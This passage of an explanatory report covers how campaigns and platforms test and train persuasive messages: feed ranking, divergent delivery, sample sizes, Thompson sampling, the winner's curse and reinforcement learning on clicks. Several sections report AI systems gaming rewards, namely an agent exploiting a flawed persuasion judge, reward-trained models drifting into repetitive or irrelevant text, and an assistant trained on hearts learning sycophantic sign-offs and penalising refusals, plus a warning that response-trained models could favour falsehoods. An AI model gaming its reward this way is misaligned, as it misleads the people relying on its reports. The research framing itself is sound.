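Where the platform puts a post also affects how many people respond to it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%. Participants didn't rate the lower posts as less relevant, trustworthy or well made, and they rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Unlike the WeChat researchers, Chan and colleagues found no significant effect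 of visible popularity, perhaps because every post on that feed was already popular.

Platforms often rank posts by predicted engagement, so the feed has its own feedback loop. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for 806 users in February 2023 with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The political tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and users said they wanted to see them less.

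Twitter, now X, has changed since then, but campaigns still face the same difficulty. If the agent writes a calm advert and an angry one, the platform may show the angry one to more people, whose clicks then lead the platform to show it to even more. The agent would record the angry advert as far more successful even if both were equally persuasive.

The feed can also move opinion by itself. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X in which switching users from a chronological feed to the platform's curated one moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. An agent that surveyed its audience before and after a campaign, without a control group, might attribute to the campaign a change that the feed caused.

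### Divergent delivery

The A/B tests that advertising platforms offer don't avoid these problems, because they randomize only who is eligible to receive each advert. Within each half, the platform then picks the people it predicts will respond to that particular advert. Each message therefore reaches a different mix of people, which is called divergent delivery, and the comparison is no longer random.

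*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) reports a 2018 test of 14 recruitment adverts for the City of Detroit, in which Meta's platforms showed different adverts to different mixes of people. The adverts reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who received adverts featuring a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of those who received adverts featuring a male patrol officer. This gap was modest, and the researchers could have corrected for it if the audiences had differed only by gender. But the platform chose recipients using a great deal of information that it didn't report, so the researchers couldn't correct for the other differences.

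Their worked example shows how this can make the weaker advert win. Suppose an audience consists of "poets" and "quants", and an advertiser tests an advert based on words against one based on numbers. The effects below could be extra sign-ups per thousand people.

| Advert | Effect on poets | Effect on quants | Quants among those who receive it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
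| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words advert works better on both groups. It loses because the platform shows the numbers advert mostly to quants, who respond strongly to either one. If quants had made up 57% of each advert's audience, the words advert would have won by 23 to 20. An agent that acted on the reported result would drop the better advert and write its next four in the style of the weaker one.

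Giving each advert its own control group doesn't solve this. It shows how much each advert affected the people who received it, but the two adverts still went to different sets of people.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem using Meta's internal data. Four of the five researchers work for Meta. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on traits such as age, phone type and past activity, and 22% of the differences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests that compared an advert with no advert, only 0.16% of the differences exceeded that threshold, because the platform applied the same selection to both groups.

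Burtch and colleagues defend divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser who will keep using Meta's system wants to know how the advert and the targeting perform together, which the ordinary A/B test measures. The researchers also found little or no imbalance in tests where the two adverts had identical settings, aimed to reach as many people as possible and appeared about once per person. Only three of the 181,890 tests met all their conditions, though a search of the previous two years found 17 more. Braun and Schwartz are therefore right about nearly all the tests advertisers run, although a careful experimenter can come close to a fair comparison.

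The wording of an advert can change who receives it. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, 2026) ran adverts that language models had tailored to four demographic groups. Meta's system shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, even without instructions about whom to target. The tailored adverts didn't significantly increase engagement, and survey ratings of an advert's appeal sometimes differed from how users behaved. An agent that rewrites an advert may therefore also change the audience on which it tests the new version.

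### Predicting which message will persuade

Few studies have directly compared a message's engagement with its measured persuasive effect. Swayable did so for 18 videos on progressive issues in *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think*. The company collected clicks, likes, shares and viewing time on Facebook, measured persuasion in randomised experiments with 10,000 people, and found no correlation. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, more views were associated with less persuasion in some instances. Swayable sells persuasion tests, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and 18 videos are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

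Experienced campaigners' judgement is a poor substitute for measurement. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 adverts tested on more than 500,000 people and found that common theories of persuasion also had limited power to predict which adverts worked.

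The best argument for using feedback at all is the evidence that competent writers can't spot the most persuasive advert by reading it. If they could, an agent would gain little from testing. But the same difficulty makes a poor proxy more dangerous, because nobody who reads the winning advert is likely to notice that it's the wrong one.

### Language models as a test audience

A campaign can also try its messages on a language model before any resident sees them. The simplest method is to describe a person to the model, perhaps a 58-year-old shopkeeper who drives to work, and ask how much she would support the bus lane before and after reading an advert. Repeating this with several hundred descriptions produces a simulated audience. Alternatively, the model can compare two adverts and pick the one it judges more persuasive.

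Other judges learn from records of people changing their minds. Burmester trained one on 46,846 threads from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, identifying persuasive replies by the deltas that posters award when a reply changes their view. The judge learned to rank the replies in a thread, and Burmester then scaled its scores to produce plausible shifts in opinion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead represents a person as a network of beliefs and compares its simulated exchanges with real ones on the same claim.

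Researchers check a judge by giving it messages whose effects on people are already known, preferably messages that were not in its training data, and comparing its answers with the human results. The judge might get the direction of an effect right but the size wrong, or predict the average effect well but misjudge which message works best.

The direction of an effect seems to be the easiest part to predict. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, using survey profiles of real respondents. One experiment tested whether people accept more risk when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated participants reproduced the human result in all three experiments on individuals, and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons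 involving groups. They could still misestimate the size of the effect. The original experiments appeared in 2022, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

A campaign agent has a harder task. All four bus-lane adverts are meant to increase support, so a judge that correctly predicts an increase for each doesn't help the agent choose between them. The judge would need to detect differences of perhaps a point or less between similar texts.

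Predicting whether a particular person will change their mind is harder still. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked language models to judge replies from online discussions in which the original posters had said whether each reply changed their view. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

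Judges do better at predicting which arguments people will call persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two human raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority of raters 72% of the time. A majority is easier to match than one individual, but a check that left out one rater at a time also favoured the model. However, nobody measured whether the arguments changed the raters' beliefs. The poor predictions by campaign professionals suggest that how persuasive people find an argument can be very different from how much it changes their beliefs.

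The choice of scoring method matters too. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring how persuasive language models are. Some measure changes in belief, some measure changes in behaviour, and others measure the quality of an argument. Neither this difference nor any other design feature reliably explained which methods agreed with each other.

### Learning to please the simulator

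An agent that repeatedly revises its messages to raise a judge's score will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly adds two points to an advert's predicted effect for each statistic it contains. An advert with no statistics that would move residents by three points gets a score of three. A version with four statistics would move them by only two points but gets a score of ten. The agent keeps the second version, adds more statistics and records another improvement. After a week, its scores have risen every day while the adverts have become less persuasive.

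This can happen even if the judge is accurate on ordinary adverts, because the agent keeps the texts with the highest scores, and those are the ones the judge is most likely to have overrated. Each revision starts from one of these and can move further from the texts on which researchers checked the judge.

Burmester's simulation shows why the origin of a judge's training data matters. Bots that wrote in the style of scientific authorities shifted the simulated users' opinions fastest and furthest, while bots that used emotional language did worse than the control conditions. The judge had learned from a forum whose members reward reasoned argument, so the result could equally reflect that forum's tastes or how people respond in general. The thesis also had too few simulation runs to distinguish the styles' effects with much confidence.

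Automated scores can be consistent without measuring persuasion. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), a language model scored 11,520 political replies without human raters. Repeating the scoring with randomness turned off changed the results by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. However, the scores measured how well each reply fitted an assigned political character, so a system that maximised them could learn to stay in character without persuading anyone.

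Data from real people can correct some of the error. Zhu and colleagues combined simulated answers with a sample of human answers, which they used to adjust for the model's bias. This sometimes improved on an estimate from an unrepresentative human sample alone. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the judge on measured opinion change, and it also helped an open-weight model persuade new participants. Both methods need data on real people's beliefs, which a campaign that observes only clicks doesn't have.

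### Asking people what changed their minds

An agent can also talk to people instead of relying on likes, and even a short exchange contains far more information than a click. A resident who says she now supports the lane can explain that the ambulance figures convinced her, or that she still worries about parking. The agent could ask a follow-up question and use her answer in its next message to her and in its next advert.

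On the forum r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to replies that change their view. These deltas are the closest existing example of a large-scale record of which arguments persuade people. An agent that held its own conversations could gather similar data on a topic such as a bus lane without waiting for a forum to discuss it.

But people often don't know what influenced them. Chan and colleagues' participants rarely mentioned a post's position, although it had a large effect on their choices. Someone who credits the ambulance figures may have been responding to the agent's friendliness, or may just want to end the conversation politely. The people who talk to a campaign are probably not typical of those who scroll past it, as the comments in Donati and Song's experiment suggest.

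Conversation is probably most useful for finding out what to say next. The shopkeepers' replies about delivery vans gave the agent a specific concern to address, which it could not have inferred from likes. The agent would still need a control group to find out whether addressing that concern changes any shopkeeper's mind.

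## How testing picks a better message, and how much it gains

The bus-lane agent can't tell which of its adverts is most persuasive by reading them, so it has to test them. The gain from testing depends on how much the adverts differ in persuasiveness and how precisely the agent can measure those differences. The arithmetic is the same for clicks and survey answers, but choosing by clicks can favour the wrong message, as the experiment with hostile comments showed.

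### How many people a test needs

Suppose 3% of residents would click on one advert and 4% on another. To tell such a difference from chance, experimenters work out in advance how many people an A/B test needs. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the adverts are equally good (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For two click rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people per message is

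n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in people's responses. For rates of 3% and 4%, that term is 0.0675 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each advert needs about 5,300 people.

Halving the difference between two messages roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Tests also need more people when click rates are low. At the 0.23% rate in Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, detecting that one advert drew a third more clicks than another would take about 71,000 people per advert.

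For belief change, the variation in people's answers replaces the square brackets. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 25² ÷ 1² = 9,800 survey answers per message

The test needs this many people because people differ from each other far more than any advert moves them. Campaign practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that testing costs about $2.50 per respondent, so comparing two messages this precisely would cost $49,000. Fewer people are needed if respondents answer the question both before and after seeing the advert. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the requirement to about 3,500 people per message.

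These figures assume one comparison, checked once at the end. An agent that tests twenty rewordings, all exactly as good as its current advert, should expect one false winner on average. Checking the results every hour and stopping at the first significant difference also produces false winners. This is a practical risk with agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests, and reports that the agent's bias towards helpfulness threatened the tests' statistical validity. Meta left the decision to launch a change to its staff.

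### Shifting traffic during the test

An A/B test keeps showing the weaker message to half the audience until the test ends. Bandit algorithms avoid this, and one of the oldest is Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson described in 1933. It shows each message in proportion to the chance that the message is the best, given the responses so far.

The algorithm keeps two counts for each message, clicks plus one and non-clicks plus one. These counts define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible click rate is. Before any data arrive, both counts are one and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. For each new resident, the algorithm draws a random click rate from each message's curve, shows her the message with the highest draw and adds her response to that message's counts. A message with little data has a wide curve, so its draw is sometimes high enough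 for the algorithm to show it again.

Suppose the agent first shows the ambulance and journey-time adverts to 100 people each, then updates its counts after every batch.

| Stage | Ambulance advert | Journey-time advert |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 4 clicks from 100 people | 2 clicks from 100 people |
| Counts | 5 and 97 | 3 and 99 |
| Chance of being better | 78% | 22% |
| Second batch of 1,000 people | 24 clicks from 780 people | 9 clicks from 220 people |
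| Counts | 29 and 853 | 12 and 310 |
| Chance of being better | 38% | 62% |

The ambulance advert's early lead now looks like luck, so most of the third batch will see the journey-time advert. An agent that had shown only the ambulance advert once it took the lead would not have found this out.

Statisticians judge such algorithms by their regret, the total number of clicks lost by not always showing the best message. If the true rates are 4% and 3%, showing the weaker advert to 5,300 people in an A/B test loses 53 clicks on average. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the audience. In a long campaign, making the audience ten times larger therefore adds a roughly fixed number of lost clicks instead of multiplying the loss by ten.

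A bandit algorithm can be slow to confirm that the leading message is the best. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) points out that once a message has a 95% chance of being best, Thompson sampling shows the alternatives only about once in twenty times, so it collects little more data on them. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) compared Thompson sampling with an even split in simulations based on a large email experiment at Meta. With enough recipients, both methods reliably found an email that beat the best human-written one, but Thompson sampling had about two-thirds less regret (the response lost by not always sending the best email). For a campaign, the benefit is mostly that fewer people see weak messages during the test.

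### When opinion shifts or responses arrive late

Thompson sampling works well if each message's click rate stays the same. Suppose an ambulance gets stuck in traffic on Monday and the ambulance advert does very well that week. By the following Monday people have lost interest, but the agent still counts thousands of old responses in the advert's favour, so it rarely shows other adverts that could now get more clicks.

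*What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes how an agent can follow changes in opinion if it multiplies its old counts by a number slightly below one before adding each new response. At 0.99, a response counts half as much after 69 more have arrived. But the agent then has only about 100 responses' worth of data, and at a click rate of 3% that includes about three clicks, which is too few to compare its messages.

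Late responses cause a different error. If the agent counts everyone who hasn't yet donated as a refusal, an advert that prompts people to donate after a few days will look worse than one that prompts smaller donations immediately. Waiting for the full response avoids this, but if that takes a week, the two-week bus-lane campaign has time for two rounds at most. *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) proves limits on regret when delays follow the same pattern throughout, a guarantee that is useful to a campaign that can run for a long time. Lee and colleagues restrict their method to quick feedback and warn that it may not suit small advertisers or slow results.

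Testing persuasive messages is hardest when seeing one changes how people respond later. Residents may tire of the ambulance advert after seeing it five times. In an example from *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020), Thompson sampling that ignores such effects has regret that grows in proportion to the audience, so it keeps losing clicks at the same rate. A persuasion campaign is meant to change its audience, so an agent running one can't safely assume that people will respond next week as they did today.

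### How much the best-looking message gains

Suppose the true effects of K messages vary around their average with standard deviation s, and the test measures each with a typical error of e. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), because real differences and errors both spread them out. If the effects and errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best-looking message will be m standard deviations above the average. On average m is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Only a fraction of that lead is real, namely s² ÷ (s² + e²), and multiplying the lead by this fraction gives

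expected gain = m × s² ÷ √(s² + e²)

With s and e both equal to one point, the best-looking of ten messages is expected to beat the average message by 1.54 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.1 points. Assuming the same standard deviation of 25, an error of one point requires 625 survey answers per message, or 6,250 in total.

That is far fewer than the 9,800 per message in the earlier calculation, because the agent doesn't need to be confident that its choice is best. When it chooses wrongly, it usually picks a message that is nearly as good as the best one. Coey and Hung (2022) use similar reasoning in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* to show that selecting the best options is easier than estimating how good they are.

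If the agent writes a hundred messages and splits the same 6,250 people among them, each message gets only about 62 answers. The error rises to 3.2 points and the expected gain falls to about 0.8 points.

| Messages | Answers per message | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,125 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 625 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
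| 30 | 208 | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 62 | 8.3 points | 0.8 points |

With this audience, the best number of messages to test is about thirteen. Testing a hundred would gain 1.8 points, but only with an audience ten times larger.

The calculation may underestimate the benefit of testing many messages. Coey and Hung found that the effects in real headline tests included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. If a few messages are exceptionally good, an agent that writes many has a better chance of including one, though it still needs to test them on enough people to identify it.

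### The winner's curse

The winning message's lead in the table tends to be larger than its real lead, an effect called the winner's curse. A message usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next audience.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate this overestimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong message. Suppose the winner scored eight points but its true effect was five, while another message's true effect was six. The agent overestimated the winner by three points but lost only one point by choosing it.

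In a feedback loop, the overestimate can cause further mistakes. After testing ten messages, the agent in the example would estimate its gain at 2.2 points, twice the real figure. When the winning message did worse in the next round, the agent might infer that residents had tired of it and drop a good message. Anyone assessing the campaign from the agent's reports would also overestimate how persuasive it was.

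Testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate but uses up more of the audience. Another method, shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards values that earlier experiments make plausible. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) applies it to companies' A/B tests. In the ten-message example, shrinkage would halve the measured lead. It doesn't change which message comes first when all have had the same number of viewers, but it can change the order after a bandit algorithm has shown some messages to far more people than others.

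Berman and colleagues found that no single correction worked best for every purpose, and that the uncorrected results did well for picking a message. The winner's curse is therefore a bigger problem for measuring progress than for choosing the next advert.

### Campaigns' own advertising experiments

Real values of s come from the 617 political adverts that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. The adverts were videos supporting Democratic candidates or opposing Republicans. Survey respondents watched one advert or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The experiments compared an average of about four adverts each.

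The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the variation in true effects in 2018 from 1.5 points to 1.4. The table uses the slightly smaller variation within each experiment, because a campaign chooses among its own adverts. The last column applies the formula above, again assuming answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Elections | Average effect | True variation within an experiment | People per advert | Expected gain from testing four adverts |
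|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 479 | 1.0 point |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 348 | 0.1 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 717 | 0.1 points |

On these figures, testing would have made a campaign's advertising about 40% more persuasive in 2018 but only about 10% more persuasive in 2020. In the 2020 races below presidential level, the data were consistent with all the adverts in an experiment being equally persuasive.

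Hewitt and colleagues' simulations show larger gains from testing. In them, a campaign with $5 million for advertising wins about 25,000 votes without testing and 15,000 more with it. A $1 million campaign wins 5,000 without testing and about 1,600 more with it. These campaigns spend a tenth or more of their budgets on producing and testing adverts. A tenth of the larger budget is $500,000, which would pay for ten adverts at $15,000 each and 14,000 respondents per advert, about twenty times as many as in the largest tests in the table. The simulations also assume that adverts' effects differ by about half the average effect, which is closer to the 2018 results than to those of 2020.

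Differences measured in a survey will be much smaller outside it. The researchers divide survey effects by about 100, so a gain of one percentage point would become a hundredth of a point, or one vote per 10,000 people. In their simulations, they allow for this but assume that all adverts lose the same proportion of their effect, which nobody seems to have tested. More encouragingly for campaigns, when the researchers reanalysed other studies that had retested policy adverts after six months, the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better again.

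Campaigns already do much of this testing without agents. Swayable, whose platform ran the experiments, tested adverts in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. The company is advertising its own service there, but the earlier figures also show that an agent would often compete with campaigns that test.

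### Upworthy's headline tests

The American website Upworthy ran a version of the loop with human editors. They wrote several headlines for each article, sometimes with different pictures, and showed them to randomly chosen visitors. They watched the clicks until they were satisfied, then published a winner or wrote new versions and tested again. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, covering 538 million showings from January 2013 to April 2015.

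Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives the example of an article about fracking in New York. A headline about the state's water supply drew clicks from 0.56% of viewers, while one that mentioned Yoko Ono drew 1.24%. When the researchers showed people pairs of headlines that had performed significantly differently and asked which was catchier, people did no better than guessing.

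Most of the tests were still too small to detect modest differences. The average version had 3,569 showings and a click rate of 1.52%. By the sample-size formula, a test of that size could reliably detect a better version only if its click rate was at least about 2.4%, or roughly 60% higher. Coey and Hung looked at 4,677 articles whose tests had more data. In those tests, the true differences were about 1.3 times as large as the typical error, which implies that about 63% of a measured lead was real and the rest was luck.

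In Ye and colleagues' simulations on the Upworthy data, a standard bandit algorithm got only about 2% more clicks than running an A/B test and then publishing the winner. Bandit algorithms start with no information about the messages, and news goes stale within a day or two, so they have little time to learn. Starting the algorithm with a language model's predictions added another 6% to 7% when there was little traffic, and 2% to 3% when there was more.

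The archive also shows how testing can go wrong without anyone noticing. Upworthy's staff believed that their audience could change from one day to the next, for example when a popular article about a celebrity brought in that person's fans, so a headline that won on Tuesday might have lost on Wednesday. In 22% of the tests, visitors were probably not assigned to headlines at random. Matias (2024) thinks that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, was showing everyone the same version until the copy expired. An outside scholar spotted the anomaly about a decade later. Scientists who had used the archive could rerun their analyses, and their findings held up, but an agent that learns from each test would already have used the faulty results to write its next messages.

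By the end of 2013, people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, but its success didn't last. Rivals copied its headlines, and in 2016 Facebook changed its feed to show fewer posts in that style. A campaign that finds an effective style of message could face the same response from competitors and platforms.

### What an agent changes

An agent makes it much cheaper to produce messages to test. Suppose a campaign has $100,000 for producing and testing adverts, and their true effects vary by one point. If each advert costs $15,000 and each survey answer costs $2.50, the campaign does best by making five adverts and testing each on 2,000 people, for an expected gain of about 1.0 point. If an agent produces the adverts for almost nothing, the campaign can test forty on 1,000 people each, for an expected gain of about 1.7 points.

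This assumes that the agent's adverts are as varied as a human team's. If they are forty rewordings of the same idea, and their true effects vary by only 0.3 points, the gain falls to about 0.2. An agent therefore gains more from trying different arguments than from rewording one.

Lee and colleagues' email experiment shows the value of many attempts. Meta sent each of 5.1 million people one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 refined by a language model. The best AI version had an open rate 45% higher than the best human one. But at most half of the AI versions beat the average human email, so the typical AI version was not much better. The AI had 40 attempts and people had 10, so the AI would probably have produced the winner even if it wrote no better than people.

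A model trained on past experiments helped to refine Meta's emails, but the email it rated highest finished 43rd of 50 in the test, so Meta couldn't have relied on the model's ratings instead of testing. People also reviewed the emails before they went out, so the process wasn't fully automated. The test measured only how many people opened the emails.

An agent can also start each test as soon as the last one ends. Companies are already trying this in other fields. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports online tests of an agent that proposes changes to commercial recommendation systems. One of its strategies improved four of nine measures by 2% to 3%, and the changes in the other five were too small to distinguish from zero.

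However, an agent can't create more people to test on. Gupta and Maji (2026) note in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* that A/B tests can still need a lot of traffic and time to detect small effects, although better designs such as theirs reduce the requirement. If the bus-lane group can afford 20,000 showings a week, its agent has 40,000 before the vote. Telling a 3% click rate from a 4% one takes 10,600 showings, so the agent could make only three such comparisons, however many adverts it had written.

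## Training and prompting a model on audience response

The bus-lane agent gets only three comparisons before the vote, so it has to learn as much as it can from each result when it revises its adverts. It could keep notes on what worked and read them before writing again. It could write fifty drafts and publish the one that a scoring model rates highest. Or the campaign could retrain the language model that writes the adverts, so that later ones resemble the winners.

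### Notes, search and training

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Data needed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the prompt or memory | Earlier messages, figures and replies | The text the model reads before it writes | One result is enough to start | A lucky result becomes a rule |
| Search over drafts | Many drafts, scored by a reward model | Which draft goes out | Thousands to millions of past responses, to build the reward model | The top draft is often one that the reward model overrates |
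| Training | Messages and the responses to them | The model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes | About a thousand topics with a simulated audience, or millions of comparisons with a real one | The model picks up habits that nobody intended |

The simplest method is for the agent to keep notes. After the first round, it might record that the advert about ambulances beat the one about journey times by 3% to 2%, and that shopkeepers asked about deliveries, then read these notes before writing the next advert. The model stays the same, so this works even with a commercial model that the campaign can't modify. But if the ambulance advert won by luck, the note "mention ambulances" will shape every later advert, and the agent may never test the alternative again. A campaign manager could spot the bad rule by reading the notes, which she couldn't do by reading a model's weights.

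Search needs a reward model to choose among draft replies, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, a chatbot company, built a reward model from its users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Search has to produce and score extra drafts for every message, and it can't find a message that the writing model would never draft.

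Training changes the writing model itself based on how an audience responds. In the simplest version, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several messages, an audience picks one, and further training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one picked. In reinforcement learning, a reward model or simulated audience scores a batch of the model's messages, and training makes high-scoring messages more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times.

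### Training on Facebook clicks

Advertisers on Facebook can enter an advert and have Meta's software suggest other wordings. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained AdLlama, the model behind this tool, to attract clicks. All of them work or used to work for Meta.

They started with old adverts for which someone had written several texts but kept the picture, title and targeting the same. From these they made about 7 million pairs, each consisting of a text with more clicks per view and one with fewer. A reward model learned to give each text a score, r, such that the chance of text A beating text B is

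P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two texts equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of getting the higher click rate, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only a little better than guessing. This is partly because clicks are noisy. If two texts had true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each had 2,000 views, the minimum in this dataset, the text with the lower true rate would win more than a third of the time. Meta's delivery system may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, as it does in ordinary A/B tests.

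The researchers then trained the writing model to maximise

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from where it started, and β and α set the size of the penalties. The team included the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer adverts. Even with the penalties, after a certain amount of training the scores kept rising while the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to help choose a version from before the quality fell.

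The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 versions of their adverts. Half the advertisers got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. At 6.7%, a bus-lane advert with 150 clicks would get about ten more.

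Better writing may not account for the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. AdLlama learned from a single round of past data, and advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so it wasn't a closed loop. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on.

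Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model at Baidu, the Chinese search company, using a reward closer to the advertiser's goal. The reward was a prediction of how often showing an advert would lead to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase. In a live test, the model raised that rate by 9.2% over Baidu's older system, compared with 5.3% for a model trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

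Few campaigns could train a model this way on their own audience. Meta's training set included about 5.5 million texts with at least 2,000 views each, for a total of at least 11 billion. The bus-lane group can afford 40,000 views, so it would have to use a reward model that someone else had built, or a simulated audience.

A simulated audience also provides information that a real one can't. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that it is hard to tell from a reward at the end of a conversation which remark affected the outcome. They therefore estimate a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn, using probabilities from inside the model that plays the listener.

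### Automated advertising in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a business could automate most of the work of advertising on Meta. In Advantage+, Meta's set of automated tools, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026) reported that Meta was also adding AI agents to create and optimise campaigns.

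Advertising agencies complained that Advantage+ had added links, translations and AI-made images to adverts without their consent, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). One agency, Exverus, pulled adverts that were already running. Under terms that took effect on 30 October, advertisers alone are responsible for such edits.

Meta's software can therefore write adverts, deliver them, observe the responses and choose which adverts to show, with little supervision. However, software can edit an advert without using the results, and these complaints don't show that Meta's software was working out new arguments from each round of responses.

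Meta has repeatedly retrained its social chatbots on live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with live releases between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight new models that Meta tested on users increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. This is the same kind of loop as the bus-lane agent's, except that Meta produced a new model every few weeks rather than a new advert every afternoon, and aimed for engagement rather than persuasion.

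### What the reward leaves out

Another Meta experiment shows how training on response can produce unwanted behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the strongest training earned 28% more hearts. But people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and strong training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model's scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. The reward model gave low scores even to proper refusals, since users rarely leave hearts on them.

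The sign-offs were harmless, but the same process could produce lies. If the reward counts only how people respond, training will favour a false message over a true one when the false one does even slightly better. This can happen without anyone asking for deception or the model intending to deceive.

### Winning over simulated customers and voters

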